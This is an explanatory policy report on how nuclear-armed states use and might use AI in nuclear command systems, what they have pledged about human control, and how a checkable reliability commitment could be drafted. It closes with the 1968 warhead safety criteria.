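# How states can communicate and verify commitments to trustworthy AI in nuclear command systems before deployment

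## What nuclear command systems do and why rivals want assurance about AI in them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect an attack, support decisions on nuclear use and send orders to its forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom as nuclear-weapon states, but not India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The United States has said publicly that its nuclear command uses artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly machine learning, in which software learns rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Other nuclear-armed states may be doing the same without saying so.

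If such software fails in one state, people in another may die. Rivals therefore have a stake in how well each tests its systems, and a state with a sound system has a reason to demonstrate this, ideally before deployment. Most public information about NC3 concerns the American system, so it serves as the example here.

### The five functions

US doctrine divides the work into five functions, which Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sets out. (Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.)

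- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces.
- Planning: drawing up and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and events around the world.
- Decision-making: assessment, review and consultation on whether to use the weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out the decision, including a decision to stop.

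The United States' nuclear command system alone includes more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate cited in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). Most of them serve conventional as well as nuclear missions.

Nuclear command systems must follow what Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the "always/never rule". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work when he has not. If a false warning leads the president to give a genuine order, the system can carry it out without breaking this rule. Protection against that mistake must come from the quality of the president's information.

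### One warning, from sensor to order

Much of the planning and force management happens before any warning arrives, and AI is easiest to introduce there. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) describes software that can predict when a missile part will fail so that mechanics can replace it just before it does, work out the best flight path for a cruise missile, or flag worrying items in the records of people with access to the weapons for a human to review. People have time to check these outputs. Some of the tools already exist outside the nuclear world, and Lin cites an AI maintenance program that the US Air Force selected in 2023.

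According to Hays, if a missile were launched at the United States, an infrared satellite would probably detect the heat of its engine first, and ground radars would then track it. Leaders would have 15 to 30 minutes if the missile came from another continent and only minutes if it came from a submarine. Conventional software already handles much of this stage. Since the 1970s, satellites have automatically distinguished missile plumes from the background, and a system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment merges the raw sensor feeds. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat.

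AI could merge those feeds faster and discount space debris or reflected sunlight more reliably. Hays reports that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in a cluttered sky, though an experiment in missile defence is still some way from a warning system in service.

The warning goes from the sensors to officers, who convene a series of conferences over secure lines. The first conference is to assess the data. If the data prove reliable, the next is to choose a response and the last is to oversee the orders. The conferences link the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the country's nuclear forces. The president picks from prepared options, or ones that planners have adapted to the crisis, and proves his identity with codes on a card.

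Software in the command centres already lays out options and their consequences. AI could go further by simulating how the adversary would react, recommending a course of action or reordering the list of targets as intelligence comes in. Saltini and colleagues expect AI in NC3 to be used mainly for warning and decision support, followed by targeting. They acknowledge that secrecy forced them to rely on inference. For example, they think AI is likely in the next version of a Navy data link, although its maker, BAE Systems, does not explicitly mention AI. Almost everything in the open literature about AI at the decision stage is inferred from official hints.

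If the president orders a strike, the Pentagon's command centre sends out an emergency action message, a short encrypted code. It travels simultaneously by radio, satellite and, for submerged submarines, very-low-frequency signals that penetrate seawater. Crews check it against sealed codes they already hold, and no single person can act on it alone. AI could help by routing messages around jamming or detecting intruders on the network, and Hays describes a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop autonomous agents for cyber defence. Electronic locks on most US warheads deliberately slow the last step, and Hays observes that software tuned for speed would work against them.

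AI output can also reach the president from outside NC3, and Shanahan considers this the less understood danger. An analyst outside the nuclear chain might use a language model to help with an assessment, which then feeds into a broader one that reaches a crisis conference without any indication of its origins. Shanahan wants US leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option. Conventional programmes raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Pentagon is building a network that uses AI tools to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all its services. The network is meant for conventional war, but Hays considers those tools directly relevant to NC3. A commitment limited to AI formally within NC3 would cover neither these tools nor the analyst's use of a language model.

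### What is on the record

On 17 March 2026 Richard Correll, the commander of US Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM), told Congress in written testimony that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". He said they are used to analyze vast data streams. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the line as a sign of growing risk. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for restraint.

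Correll went further than his predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, who had used the future tense. In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that STRATCOM "will use" AI to speed up human decisions and that there were opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture. Six months later Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, part of which Shanahan quotes, unless "directly" is read narrowly. Correll's sentence does not settle the matter either, because STRATCOM could rely on AI every day for intelligence analysis and staff work without having put any between a sensor and a launch order.

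Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear integration is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense. They said the department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their nuclear example was the cybersecurity of NC3. Their account is compatible with Correll's, and together the two suggest that AI is being used to work with the data around nuclear command and to defend its networks. There is very little public evidence of AI in warning or decision-making itself.

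Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that deeper integration has begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have given the US nuclear weapons laboratories access to their models. That access is weak evidence of deeper integration, because it lets cleared researchers try the models on research tasks and assess the nuclear risks the models pose, and the laboratories do not run the warning network.

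The public knows even less about the other eight nuclear states. Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody outside government knows how any specific nation uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command. The open literature does outline how some of these systems are structured. Russia, like the United States, runs a sprawling Cold War system under a single decision-maker. It also inherited Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for sending a retaliatory order if the leadership was dead, so automation in Russian nuclear command predates the current wave of AI. China's system is simpler and newer, which Saltini and colleagues expect will let it adopt new technology quickly. India and Pakistan each place authority in a body under the prime minister and keep their command centres close to the capital, which raises worries about single points of failure.

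None of this shows which of them has put AI into which systems. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior official for arms control on the US National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how each country brings AI into its military is "a well-kept secret". An official who has to judge a rival's system therefore starts with little knowledge of how it uses AI.

### The case for and against

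Supporters of integration argue mainly that AI could give leaders more time to decide. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control who spoke alongside Vaddi, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because early warning and detection could benefit so much from AI. Software that recognises attacks and rejects false signals sooner could give the president more minutes to choose a response or decide to wait. Hays similarly argues that clearer data would allow longer conferences with more participants.

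The other benefits are more modest and more plausible. Maintenance software keeps equipment working. Cyber defence and message routing have to happen faster than any human operator can manage. Lin adds that AI could strengthen human control in the literal sense by checking the identity of people trying to enter a weapons site, including by their gait.

Opponents' first objection is that AI can make errors. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a live US warning computer. Lin thinks an AI integrating the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the result for a real attack, because a good training tape looks exactly like one. An adversary can also cause errors by corrupting a model's training data. Shanahan warns that when several models feed one another, a small error in one can grow into a large one by the time it reaches a commander.

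Errors in machine-learning models are harder to catch because the models are opaque. An engineer can in principle follow a conventional program from input to output, but a machine-learning model stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. It also finds correlations without identifying causes. If the software reported, say, 97 per cent confidence that an attack was under way, a president would have no useful way to find out why. People under stress also tend to defer to machines, which psychologists call automation bias.

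AI could also reduce the time people have to decide. Nothing guarantees that the president will get the minutes it saves. Kimball expects the faster tempo to squeeze out human oversight of both the war plans and the decision itself, and Hays worries that predictive software might suggest a pre-emptive strike faster than political leaders could vet it.

Which side is right about time depends largely on what the state plans to do with a warning. Lin stresses launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the incoming weapons land, so a false report can start a war. A state able and willing to absorb a first strike can wait for explosions to confirm the report, which makes the same software, with the same error rate, much less dangerous. The United States deliberately keeps unclear whether it would launch on warning or wait.

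Lin also proposes six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

- mistakes cost little;
- businesses are pursuing something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- there is a known right answer to compare it with;
- the rest of the system can run without the AI;
- some independent means exists to contain the worst failure.

Predictive maintenance meets nearly all of these. Attack warning does badly on the first three and cannot meet the fourth, because there is no record of real large-scale nuclear attacks. Warning is also where supporters hope for the biggest gain, so states most need strong evidence for the use where they will find it hardest to get. Shanahan judged in 2025 that language models were too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions, and Kimball repeated this in July 2026. But models change quickly, and only a test of the particular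 system can show whether this general judgement still applies to it.

### Why one state's software is another state's problem

The most obvious reason for states to care whether a rival's nuclear command system is reliable is that a mistaken launch could hit them, but an unreliable system can do harm without ever raising a false alarm. Shanahan notes that the mere perception that a state is adding AI to its nuclear command, or reducing human oversight, could be destabilising. A government that believes its rival's warning software is prone to false alarms has reason to disperse its missiles early in a crisis. The rival's sensors then detect the dispersal, which looks like preparation for an attack.

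Many systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a state may read a cyberattack on its conventional command network as an attempt to disarm it. Lin imagines an AI authorized to attack satellites by non-nuclear means in a conventional war. If the satellites also supported nuclear forces, their owner could see the attack as a strategic threat, even though no one had put AI into nuclear command.

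Each rival is therefore safer if the other's early warning works well. This shared interest does not extend to every military use of AI. Both Lin and Shanahan discuss software that would find submarines hidden at sea, the forces that a state counts on to survive a first strike. Proof that such software is reliable would frighten the other side more, because the better it works, the more it threatens their submarines. Assurances of reliability can calm fears about warning, communications and weapon safety, but not fears about a rival's growing ability to strike first.

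### Why the time before deployment matters

The United States is replacing its Cold War NC3 equipment, much of it analogue, with digital systems. Saltini and colleagues see this modernisation as the main opportunity to introduce AI. While a system is still being designed, engineers can cheaply put the AI in a module that operators can switch off, keep a second path for sensor data that bypasses the AI, or leave the AI out.

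Once the system is in service, crews have trained on it, planners count on the minutes it saves, and the old equipment may be gone. NC3 cannot shut down for repairs, since a gap would put deterrence in doubt. A state that finds a serious fault at that stage has strong reasons to keep quiet and keep using the system. Finding the same fault before deployment causes a delay and some embarrassment. The rival also gains from early discovery, because no force yet depends on the system and neither side has had to adjust its plans to it.

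The United States already requires certification, which Hays describes as a formal process to ensure that an NC3 system will perform exactly as intended, even under attack. This gives rivals little assurance, because the directives that govern it are classified. Hays also finds that newer networks, which mix many military and commercial satellites, are going into service faster than officials can work out how to certify them, so uncertified data may end up contributing to nuclear warning. "Before deployment" is therefore hard to define, because a component can start to influence decisions before anyone has formally admitted it to NC3. Retraining adds to the difficulty, since a retrained model is in some respects a new system that needs a new test.

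### Two kinds of commitment, two kinds of claim

States have so far talked mostly about control. A human-control commitment is a promise that people, not machines, will decide on nuclear use. A reliability commitment is a promise that a technology will not enter NC3 until it has met a stated standard of performance and safety. Lin shows how much the two can differ by imagining a system in which AI handles every step from satellite data to a confident recommendation, which a national leader then accepts or rejects. There is a human in the loop, but the leader's only information comes from the software. Lin adds that existing promises leave unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of warning data or only the final decision. A state could also fully keep a reliability commitment by testing a system to the highest standard, yet allow it to act with no person involved.

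A state that wants others to believe either promise has to make claims about its system, and these also come in two kinds. An architecture claim describes how the system is built or connected. For example, a state would be making one if it said it had followed Kimball's proposal to keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. An inspector with access could in principle check this claim by tracing the connections, without knowing how good the software is.

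A performance claim is about how well the system works, such as "fewer than one false alarm in a million cases". It needs testing to support it, and it means little unless "case" is defined. If each event counts as a case and the system assesses a thousand events a day, a rate of one in a million means one false alarm about every two years and nine months.

Neither kind of claim can replace the other. An AI with no connection to any launcher can still lead a president to believe that missiles are on the way. The American rule that two independent sensor systems must agree before an alert goes out is a matter of architecture, but its value depends on the two systems not making the same mistake. If engineers later run both streams of data through a single AI model, one error in the model can corrupt both, and the alert will still appear to have two sources.

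## What nuclear-armed states have promised so far

The public promises about AI in nuclear command consist of a few sentences, nearly all of them commitments to human control. Officials have repeated them since 2022 with small changes of wording that affect how much they cover. A promise about "the decision to use nuclear weapons" covers one of the five functions of nuclear command, while a promise about everything that informs the decision also covers the satellites and radars.

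### The American, British and French pledge

The United States, the United Kingdom and France submitted a joint working paper on responsible practices for nuclear-weapon states to the August 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use, and described this as long-standing policy. The Biden administration repeated the idea in its Nuclear Posture Review that October, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as to start.

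No other pledge by a nuclear-armed state covers as much. "Informing" includes the warning data and the conferences that assess them, and "executing" includes the transmission of the order. But each government can decide which actions are "critical". For example, software might discard sensor readings that it classifies as reflected sunlight before any officer sees them. A government could treat that filtering as routine and leave it to the machine, or treat it as critical and have a person check it, and claim in either case to have kept its word. "Involvement" is also loose, since an officer who watches a screen and may object is involved.

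Britain had made a narrower promise two months before the conference, in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The government said it would keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI in its strategic systems. That promise permits AI almost anywhere in those systems, provided politicians still control the weapons.

The joint pledge outlasted the US administration that helped make it. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) records that a French diplomat restated it at the United Nations on 31 October 2025, on behalf of all three countries and in nearly the same words. President Trump's government had no legal obligation to keep it.

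### The sentence that left the Political Declaration

In February 2023 the US State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of good practices that it invited other governments to endorse. The February text repeated the nuclear pledge almost word for word but addressed it to all states. The final version of November 2023 omitted the pledge. More than fifty states, including Britain and France but not Russia or China, have endorsed that version.

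The drafters may have dropped the sentence because most of the governments that the United States hoped would endorse the declaration have no nuclear weapons. The change did not affect the pledges that three states had already made, but it allowed any other nuclear-armed state to endorse the declaration without promising anything specific about nuclear command.

### China, the United States and one shared phrase

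When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), later quoted this phrase. The affirmation matters mainly because China took part. It is also much narrower than the 2022 pledge, since a state could automate every step before and after the decision and still comply.

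Besides the narrower wording, the United States has made a broader promise, which it has since repeated. China appears to have made no public promise about the information that reaches its leaders or about what happens to an order after they give it.

### What Congress wrote into law

Congress also declared it American policy, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, enacted in December 2024, that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it listed were the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

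"Positive action" is a stricter requirement than "involvement" because a person has to do something before the process can continue. A design in which an order goes ahead unless somebody objects within thirty seconds would not meet it. The requirement covers the execution of a decision, but not people's role in assessing a warning. It is also a statement of policy that a future Congress can change. It has no test, deadline or inspector, and foreign governments cannot invoke it.

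### India's principle

India's delegate said in November 2025, while explaining a vote at the United Nations, that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). On 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, a member of the Indian parliament speaking for his country at the UN, said that India espouses "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans".

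News India Times, in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), reported the speech as a call for a human in the loop. The words it quotes from Tewari are narrower and cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the China–US affirmation does. They also use "should", which expresses a principle for everyone, where an earlier version used "would" to describe Indian practice. A single verb is weak evidence of a difference, especially since the earlier version comes from a machine transcript. A clearer difference is that Tewari said India was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement, while the report records no such offer for the AI principle.

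### Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but makes no promise about AI. Russian diplomats have argued against making such promises now, saying that states do not yet agree on what "artificial intelligence" and "human control" mean. By that argument, the China–US affirmation would also be premature.

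Pakistan, Israel and North Korea appear to have made no comparable pledge. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that Pakistan, speaking about military AI in general, warned the UN that armed forces already use AI to identify targets and that the technology could worsen existing problems if humans do not control it. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly describe how it commands them.

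North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces is close to the opposite of a commitment to human control. It requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. That does not necessarily mean a machine would launch the strike, since officers could carry it out on orders issued in advance. But the law gives rivals no assurance that a person will weigh the evidence at the time.

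### What the General Assembly asked for in resolution 80/23

Mexico tried to turn these scattered statements into a common expectation. It began consultations in July 2025 and brought a draft resolution to the First Committee, the General Assembly body that deals with disarmament. The Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

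In paragraph 1 the Assembly "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. This is wider than any national pledge, because it covers the systems as a whole and has no qualifier such as "critical". Despite the word "demands", the Assembly can recommend such measures to states but cannot oblige them to comply.

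In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states without a published policy on the subject to issue one. The policy should state that nuclear command systems that integrate AI will remain subject to human control and oversight and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It should be "operationalizing", meaning that it should set out how the state will put this principle into practice. States should also inform "relevant forums" about these measures and the mechanisms for implementing them.

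A government that wanted to do little would find several ways out:

- The Assembly asks states to inform others "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security", so a state can withhold anything it considers sensitive.
- It addresses only states that have "not yet" acted. France, Britain, the United States and China can each point to an existing pledge, although none of the pledges explains how the state puts it into practice.
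- If "nuclear-weapon States" has its NPT meaning, paragraph 2 does not reach India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea at all.
- No particular forum is to receive the information.

Mexico had told the Committee that the draft would create no new mechanism and cost nothing (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). That probably helped win votes, but without a mechanism, nobody is responsible for collecting the reports or noticing when a state fails to send one.

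The promise that a system will not start a nuclear decision by itself is an architecture claim, which a state could support by describing how the system's parts connect. Paragraph 2 does not call for a performance claim, so a state could comply fully without disclosing how often its warning software is wrong.

### Why the nuclear-armed states did not vote for it

The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the resolution's nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India abstained. RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, writes in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. China is not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained,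 even though the resolution quotes China's own affirmation with approval.

France, Britain and the United States explained their no votes in a single sentence, saying that the draft did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They then repeated their own pledge of human control. Their complaint is fair, since the only benefits the draft mentions are for disarmament, such as better verification. It does not mention earlier or clearer warning of an attack. But the complaint is a weak reason for voting no, because Australia made much the same one and voted yes. Japan, which also wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, abstained.

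The wording suggests two other possible reasons, though neither appears in the three states' joint explanation. They had promised control over "critical" actions, whereas paragraph 1 covers whole systems. Paragraph 2 would also have committed them politically to publishing how they implement a promise they have so far stated in one sentence.

Another vote that day suggests that France and Britain objected to something specific to nuclear command. The Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed. France and Britain neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States had broader objections. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's fear that the general resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised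 control over the technology.

Russia gave the fullest explanation. Its delegate called the initiative "clearly premature" because states had no shared definition of AI or human control, and said that any commitment made without one would be speculative. He also objected to separating AI in nuclear command from the wider strategic balance, and wanted the discussion to take place mainly among nuclear-armed states.

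The point about definitions is sound, as the American, British and French pledge shows how much can depend on an undefined word. Switzerland made a related criticism, that the text did not address what human control specifically requires in the nuclear field, but it voted yes because it found the concerns legitimate and thought the consultations had made the text more focused and balanced. Russia treated the lack of definitions as a reason not to start. Its preference for talks among nuclear-armed states is easier to defend, because those states know the systems, but such talks would exclude the governments that had raised the question.

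India raised several of these objections. Its delegate agreed that AI in nuclear command raises questions, but said that the concepts lacked a common interpretation, that AI might improve nuclear command, and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. Pakistan, Israel, North Korea and China all explained their positions on other drafts before the vote, but did not speak about this one.

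Some supporters thought the text was too weak. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original ambition in search of agreement, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back". Those states would have to act on the text, but none voted for it despite the concessions.

### The NPT conference and the UN debate in 2026

The NPT review conference of 2026 gave the five nuclear-weapon states another chance to agree on common wording. It ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press noted in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed language on AI. The failure alone does not show who opposed such language, because a dispute on any subject can prevent adoption of the whole final document. Russia is an obvious candidate because it had told other states a few months earlier that the subject was not ripe, but France, Britain and the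 United States had also voted against Mexico's text. Evidence from the negotiations would be needed to show that Russia alone blocked a passage on AI.

Discussion of military AI continued separately in Geneva, where governments and non-governmental organisations met from 15 to 17 June. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes this as the first such meeting under UN auspices. It followed from the general resolution on military AI, which France and Britain had not opposed, and its remit was much wider than nuclear command.

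The Assembly had put AI in nuclear command on the provisional agenda for its next session, which began in September 2026. India made its 19 October statement during the First Committee's debate at that session. PressAfrik reports that in the same month the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control of military AI, while the United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain. These reports describe speeches, and neither mentions a vote on a successor to resolution 80/23. According to PressAfrik, supporters of international rules will next meet in Nairobi in April 2027, at an intergovernmental summit on responsible military AI.

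### How little the texts say about reliability

The table compares the main texts on the points that matter to an official who has to rely on them.

| Text | Whom it binds | Functions covered | Reliability of the AI | Evidence or reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint working paper, 2022 (restated 2025) | France, UK, US, politically | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Not mentioned in the pledge | None |
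| Political Declaration, final text, 2023 | Endorsing states, politically | Military AI in general, with no nuclear pledge | Testing and assurance, no threshold | "Appropriate information" on implementation |
| China–US affirmation, 2024 | China and US, politically | Decision to use | Not mentioned | None |
| US defence act, 2024 | US government, as domestic policy | Weapon functioning, validation of communications, execution of decisions | Indirectly, as the integrity of safeguards | None in the statement of policy |
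| Indian statements, 2025 and 2026 | India, politically | Decision to use | Not mentioned | None |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | No state legally | All nuclear command, control and communications systems | A stated concern, no standard | Voluntary information to "relevant forums" |

None of these texts sets a reliability threshold, but the Political Declaration comes closest to a reliability commitment. Endorsing states say they should subject the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing" for well-defined uses and throughout its life. They should also monitor systems that keep learning to make sure critical safety features have not degraded. For nine months in 2023, the same American text contained both this passage and the nuclear pledge.

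The testing passage still matters to nuclear command because warning software is military AI, even if the declaration does not say so. A rival could reasonably ask the United States, Britain or France how it applies the passage to its warning systems. But the rival could not show that any of them had broken the commitment, because each government decides for itself how much testing is appropriate.

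The resolution addresses reliability only in its preamble, where the Assembly gives its reasons. The preamble expresses concern about malfunction, intrusion, bias and hallucination (output that a model invents), and warns that misleading output could lead to accidental nuclear use. The operative paragraphs do not require states to test for any of these problems. Even the statement of concern divided supporters. Switzerland abstained on that paragraph because it seemed to mix the general weaknesses of digital systems with those specific to AI, and might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The objection to "directly" is fair where a person still has to give the order, but a leader could give that order because the software was wrong.

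No government has publicly interpreted human control as implying reliability. That reading is sensible, since people do not really control a system whose output they cannot judge, and the 2022 pledge's reference to "informing" gives it some support. But the China–US and Indian statements are hard to read this way, because they cover only the decision itself.

States may have internal standards that the diplomatic texts do not mention. The United States certifies its nuclear command systems under classified rules, and other states may do the same. But the texts do not commit any state to telling a rival what its standard is or whether a system has met it. Paragraph 2 of the resolution would allow such a commitment. If a state made human control of its warning system depend on the software passing a test, it could report that test as one of its "implementation mechanisms" without waiting for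 a new agreement.

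## Writing a commitment that can be checked

To make a commitment checkable, its drafters have to describe in advance what would violate it. The pledge "we will use only trustworthy AI in nuclear command" doesn't do this. If the software raised a false alarm, the government could answer that the tool was trustworthy and the circumstances were unusual, and no rival could prove otherwise. A state also has to decide what the software must do to pass a test before it can report that test as one of its "implementation mechanisms".

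### Six things to settle

Drafters should name both the technology and its function, because "AI" covers very different software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop whose participants rated early warning a low-stakes use if the software merges data by following human-written rules. They saw more risk in generative AI, which produces new text or images. A narrow description, such as "a classifier that ranks satellite detections for a duty officer", leaves every other use unapproved.

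The commitment should also specify the conditions of use: which sensors feed the tool, how much data it handles, who operates it, and how an enemy may try to deceive it. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) shows why these conditions should include crises. A warning algorithm trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might mistake a conventional strike or a demonstration nuclear explosion for the start of a nuclear assault. If officials approve a tool only on peacetime data, they know little about how it will behave in a crisis, when its output matters most.

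The threshold needs a number, a unit and a limit for each kind of error. Making a detector less sensitive usually reduces false alarms but increases missed launches, so a state that limits only one kind of error can meet its target by letting the other increase. For example, software that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but misses every launch. The Federation of American Scientists recommends checking whether a change of doctrine or a simpler upgrade could bring the same benefit at less risk. Drafters can build in a similar comparison by requiring the new tool to do at least as well as the software it replaces, on the same data.

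Before testing begins, officials should also specify the kinds of test, the source of the data and the amount of uncertainty they will accept in the result. Otherwise, developers can run many tests and report only the best results. These specifications don't settle whether any feasible amount of testing can demonstrate a very low error rate.

Someone then has to decide whether the tool has passed. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the US Senate in June, offers a model, although it covers autonomous weapons, not nuclear command. Under the bill, a weapon would need approval before formal development and again before fielding. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would jointly verify the design at the first stage. A nuclear version should also specify who may waive the standard, because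 a waiver that nobody has to record can make the commitment meaningless.

Finally, the drafters have to list the changes that void the approval. Three matter most:

- Retraining can alter a model's behaviour everywhere at once, so a version with a better average score may fail on cases that the old one handled.
- A new data feed brings noise and errors that the model may never have met.
- A new connection can turn harmless output into dangerous output. The software stays the same, but another system may now treat its ranking as a trigger.

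The operating environment can also change while the software stays the same, for example when a rival fields a missile whose exhaust looks different to an infrared sensor. Schiff's bill would have the Pentagon monitor both the environment and the design for changes. An expiry date is a cruder safeguard that works even if the monitoring fails. Either way, nuclear command cannot pause while engineers retest, so the state must keep an older method ready to take over.

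### Where to ban, where to set conditions

A ban applies regardless of test results. A conditional bar, such as a reliability commitment, keeps a technology out until it meets a stated standard. A risk-tiered rule requires more evidence when a failure could cause more harm. A ban is the easiest to judge, since a single counterexample shows that it has been broken, but it gives up whatever benefit the technology offers. Tiers keep more of the benefit but depend heavily on who assigns them.

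The case for a ban on AI is strongest in force direction, the sending of orders. Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Such a ban would give up little, because a president can give an order without AI. Some analysts want automated retaliation because they fear leaders will have too little time to respond, but *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), calls this highly risky and advises against it. The drafters of a ban still have to define "launch", or the ban might also cover maintenance software on a missile.

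Message routing belongs to the same function, but a conditional bar suits it. NTI rates AI that makes communications more reliable as fairly low risk and probably stabilising. Engineers can generate many test messages and compare each delivered message with the original. They should test orders to stop as carefully as orders to strike.

Commitments on situation monitoring, which includes early warning, are harder to write. A ban would exclude software that might prevent a war by improving detection, but admitting software without checking it risks a false alarm that might start one. The Arms Control Association considers it premature to rely on algorithms even for pattern analysis in early warning, because developers have no real data on nuclear operations and must simulate it. A conditional bar answers this objection if the state is willing to exclude the tool for as long as the evidence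 falls short.

Specialists disagree most about decision support. NTI groups it with communications as low-risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a later roundtable whose participants thought decision support could present extreme risks. NTI and the participants may have had different tools in mind. If a program retrieves the current readiness of each submarine, its answers can be checked, so a state could allow it if it met set conditions. A program that recommends whether to use nuclear weapons has no known right answer to test against. Any condition placed on it would be either impossible to meet or meaningless, so an outright ban is more honest than a conditional one.

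In planning, people have time to check the AI's work, which favours setting tiers of scrutiny. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that a model of Chinese decision-making could help American planners judge how Beijing might react to different strikes. This use is demanding because nobody has data on how Chinese leaders respond to a nuclear strike. If the model's predictions shape the options prepared for the president, they deserve nearly as much scrutiny as advice given during a crisis. Software that checks a plan for arithmetic errors needs far less.

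Most of force management belongs in the lowest tier. Participants in the 2025 workshop agreed that AI for maintenance carried little risk and might make the weapons safer. But force management also includes ordering nuclear forces to disperse, which can alarm a rival. A tool that recommends dispersal should be in a higher tier than one that orders spare parts.

### The 1968 warhead criteria

Nuclear weapons engineering offers a precedent for setting a numerical safety limit before a system is built. In January 1968, an American B-52 bomber crashed near Thule, Greenland, and the conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. That March, Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy matters, set limits on the probability that a new warhead would detonate by accident before receiving the signals that arm it. The limit was one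 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and one in a million per abnormal event, such as a fire or a crash.

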